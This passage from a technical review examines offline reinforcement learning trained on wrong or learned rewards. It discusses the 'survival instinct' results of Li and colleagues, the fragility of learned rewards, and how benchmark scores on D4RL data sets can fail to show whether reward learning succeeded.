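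Flaws in a learned reward can go unnoticed if experiments test only the policy that trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that some rewards learned from preferences fail when a new policy trains on them from scratch. In tabular and continuous control problems, the severity of these failures depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories in the data. This is plausibly because a reward model that trains alongside a policy learns mostly from that policy's behaviour, whereas a new policy may reach situations where nobody has corrected the reward.

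### Penalised learners with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the opposite case by replacing the rewards in standard offline data sets. One version set every reward to zero, another used random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five offline algorithms.

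The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm for which they prove a form of pessimism, on simulated robots from the D4RL collection. The hopper has one leg, and its episode ends if it falls. The half-cheetah runs on two legs, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Data | Copying the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
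|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed policies ("medium-replay") | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

With the medium hopper data, training with any of the three wrong rewards worked better than training with the true one, and far better than copying the data. With the expert half-cheetah data, training reached expert performance whichever reward was used. But the true reward was clearly better when the data mixed good and bad behaviour.

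### How the penalty replaces the reward

In the worked example for directly observed rewards, one good action is well recorded and 100 poor actions have one record each. Setting all rewards to zero leaves only the penalties, 0.008 for the good action and 0.815 for each poor one, so the learner picks the good action. If the ratings have their signs reversed, the good action scores −0.7 − 0.008 = −0.708 and a typical poor one scores −0.5 − 0.815 = −1.315. A poor action then wins only if its single rating was off by more than three standard deviations, which happens in about 11% of data sets. In the rest, the learner still picks the good action because its many records give it a much smaller penalty. With 25 records for each poor action, a typical one would score −0.663, higher than the good action's −0.708, and the learner would choose badly.

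If the reversed ratings reflect what people really want, then by the same calculation the learner gives them the action they like least in 89% of data sets, because the data barely cover the actions they prefer.

Over many steps, the penalty also discourages actions that lead out of the data later. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the learned policy is nearly optimal for every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data, including one that pays −K everywhere else. Under single-policy coverage, some policy never leaves the data, and it earns at least −1 per step. A policy that spends a share u of its time outside earns at most 1 − (K + 1)u per step. If the learned policy may fall short by at most e per step, then

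u ≤ (2 + e)/(K + 1).

With K = 199 and a negligible e, the learned policy spends at most about 1% of its time outside the data, whatever the labels are.

Staying inside the data helps only if doing so leads to good behaviour. In the medium hopper data, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy must keep the robot upright to stay within the recorded situations. Recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, but ATAC with zero reward kept the robot up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. The score in these data is almost proportional to episode length, so surviving longer also meant moving further. The half-cheetah never falls, so staying inside its data does not favour good behaviour in this way.

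The theorem of Li and colleagues combines the two parts. A sufficiently pessimistic learner trained on any reward in a class is nearly optimal under the true reward if the data have a "positive bias", meaning that every policy that nearly maximises such a reward while staying within the data is also close to the best under the true reward. The condition on the data comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem's main contribution is the proof that common pessimistic algorithms behave as if they were constrained to stay within the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular data set has the bias.

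### How far the experiments go

Tuning with the true reward gave the wrong-reward agents some help. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism separately for each data set and kind of label, using the setting with the best true performance in trial runs. They then retrained with new random seeds, which removes the luck of a particular run, but the setting still depended on the true reward. Someone without access to that reward could not choose the setting this way.

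When they used wrong rewards, they also removed the final step of each fall from the hopper data, because falling would otherwise count as behaviour inside the data. This removal gives the learner information about the task and explains part of the first row of the table. With the true reward and the same steps removed, ATAC's score on the random hopper data rises from 5.6 to 18.8, about the same as with random rewards. On the medium data it rises only from 84.8 to 88.1, so the wrong rewards still compare well there.

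A second set of experiments used 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for copying the data. But zero reward reduced ATAC's success rate at opening a drawer from 72% to 35%. Li and colleagues had changed the tasks so that an episode ends on success, and they note that data from the original version would generally lack the positive bias.

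The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, another offline method, scored 81.4 on medium data from a two-legged walker with the true reward, but 2.0 with zero reward and 1.2 with random rewards. ATAC scored between 72.7 and 76.8 on the same data with the wrong rewards.

If survival keeps a policy inside the data, removing unsafe steps from the data should make the policy safe. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated safety tasks. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. These high costs may be partly due to the difficulty of finding a policy that survives, which the theory doesn't account for.

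For reward learning, these results suggest that broad data coverage, usually considered helpful, can hurt when the reward is inaccurate. Broad data are more likely to contain the best behaviour, which helps a learner with an accurate reward, but they also offer more ways to survive while behaving badly. Li and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, relabelling the data with a different reward may not remove a social bias in the recorded behaviour.

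### Errors that cancel

A wrong reward can even do better than the true one because the learner has made another mistake. In an example from Pace and colleagues, the learner makes a single choice between actions a₀ and a₁. The good outcome is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Action a₀ leads to the good outcome with probability 0.8, and a₁ with probability 0.4. The learner estimates both probabilities as 0.5, with a margin of 0.4 for a₀ and 0.1 for a₁.

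A pessimistic learner that knows the true reward assigns worst-case values of 0.1 to a₀ and 0.4 to a₁, so it chooses a₁ and earns 0.4. Suppose instead that it must learn the reward and knows only that each outcome is worth between 0 and 1. Both actions have a worst-case value of 0, and if the learner breaks the tie in favour of a₀, it earns 0.8.

The 0.8 depends on that tie. No error in the reward can do better than a tie here, because every probability the learner considers possible for a₁ is also possible for a₀, so the worst case for a₀ can never be higher than the worst case for a₁. The tie disappears if the estimates are 0.6 for a₀ and 0.65 for a₁, each with a margin of 0.3. With the true reward, the worst cases are then 0.3 and 0.35, so the learner again picks a₁ and earns 0.4. If the learned reward swaps the two outcomes, the worst cases are 0.1 and 0.05, so the learner picks a₀ and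 earns 0.8.

Pace and colleagues conclude only that a policy trained with a learned reward can have a lower loss than one trained with the true reward. Such a result in an experiment is therefore not evidence that the learned reward is especially accurate.

### What a benchmark score shows about the reward

Many experiments on offline preference learning hide the rewards in a standard data set, learn a reward from comparisons, and report the score of the resulting policy. If a constant reward gives the same score, the score does not show whether the method learned anything from the comparisons. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* reported this problem in 2021, two years before the survival-instinct paper.

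The later version of that work, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), tested 17 D4RL data sets by replacing every reward with zero or with the data set's average reward. Policies were trained with an algorithm called AWR, which reduces to copying the data when all rewards are zero. The alternatives to training on the true reward were these two replacements and a random policy. The loss was the performance gap between the true reward and the best alternative, divided by the gap between the true reward and the worst. The main tests used five data sets where this loss was about 20% or more.

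Their published scores allow a direct comparison with learned rewards. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The middle column gives the better of the scores from the zero and average rewards. The last column gives the score from rewards learned from simulated comparisons, with the comparisons chosen where several reward models disagreed most.

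| Data set | Uninformative reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 86.4 |
| Merging traffic | −73 | 89.0 |
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 80 | 113.7 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 104 | 93.6 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 108 | 98.4 |

On the medium hopper data, a learned reward scores 93.6 but a constant reward scores 104, so the 93.6 is not evidence that reward learning succeeded. The mazes are much better tests because their data show an agent travelling to random places, so the learner needs the reward to determine where to go.

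But the 20% threshold is too lenient. On the random half-cheetah data, training with the true reward gave a return of 11 and training with zero reward gave −48, while the same algorithm reached 4,096 on medium data. Both policies had essentially failed to run. The fifth data set, a simulated kitchen, is no clearer, because the true and zero rewards both led to a score of 0.3, rounded to one decimal place. Each result is also an average over only three training runs. Only the two mazes and perhaps the traffic task are convincing tests of reward learning.

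Shin and colleagues also designed new tasks, some of which are harder to pass by accident. They recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long, and used the same recordings to teach different behaviours. The pole swung clockwise for about 71 steps per trajectory in the data, and for 128 steps after training on preferences for clockwise swinging. With the opposite preferences, anticlockwise swinging rose from 72 steps to 190. Training that did not depend on the reward could not produce both results from the same data. In a trial with real people, all six taught an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a complete circuit.

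The same caution applies to the experiments with artificial heavy-tailed noise in the section on ratings. A penalised learner may do well on expert data without any reward, so a robust method may do better there only because the noise disrupted its training less.

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone testing an offline algorithm also train it with wrong rewards. They propose measuring data bias by dividing the best possible score by the gap between that score and the lowest score obtained with any of the three wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the mixture of medium and expert half-cheetah data. The measure depends on both the data set and the algorithm, as the failures of CQL show, so a researcher testing a new preference learner would have to repeat the wrong-reward runs with the same algorithm and tuning.
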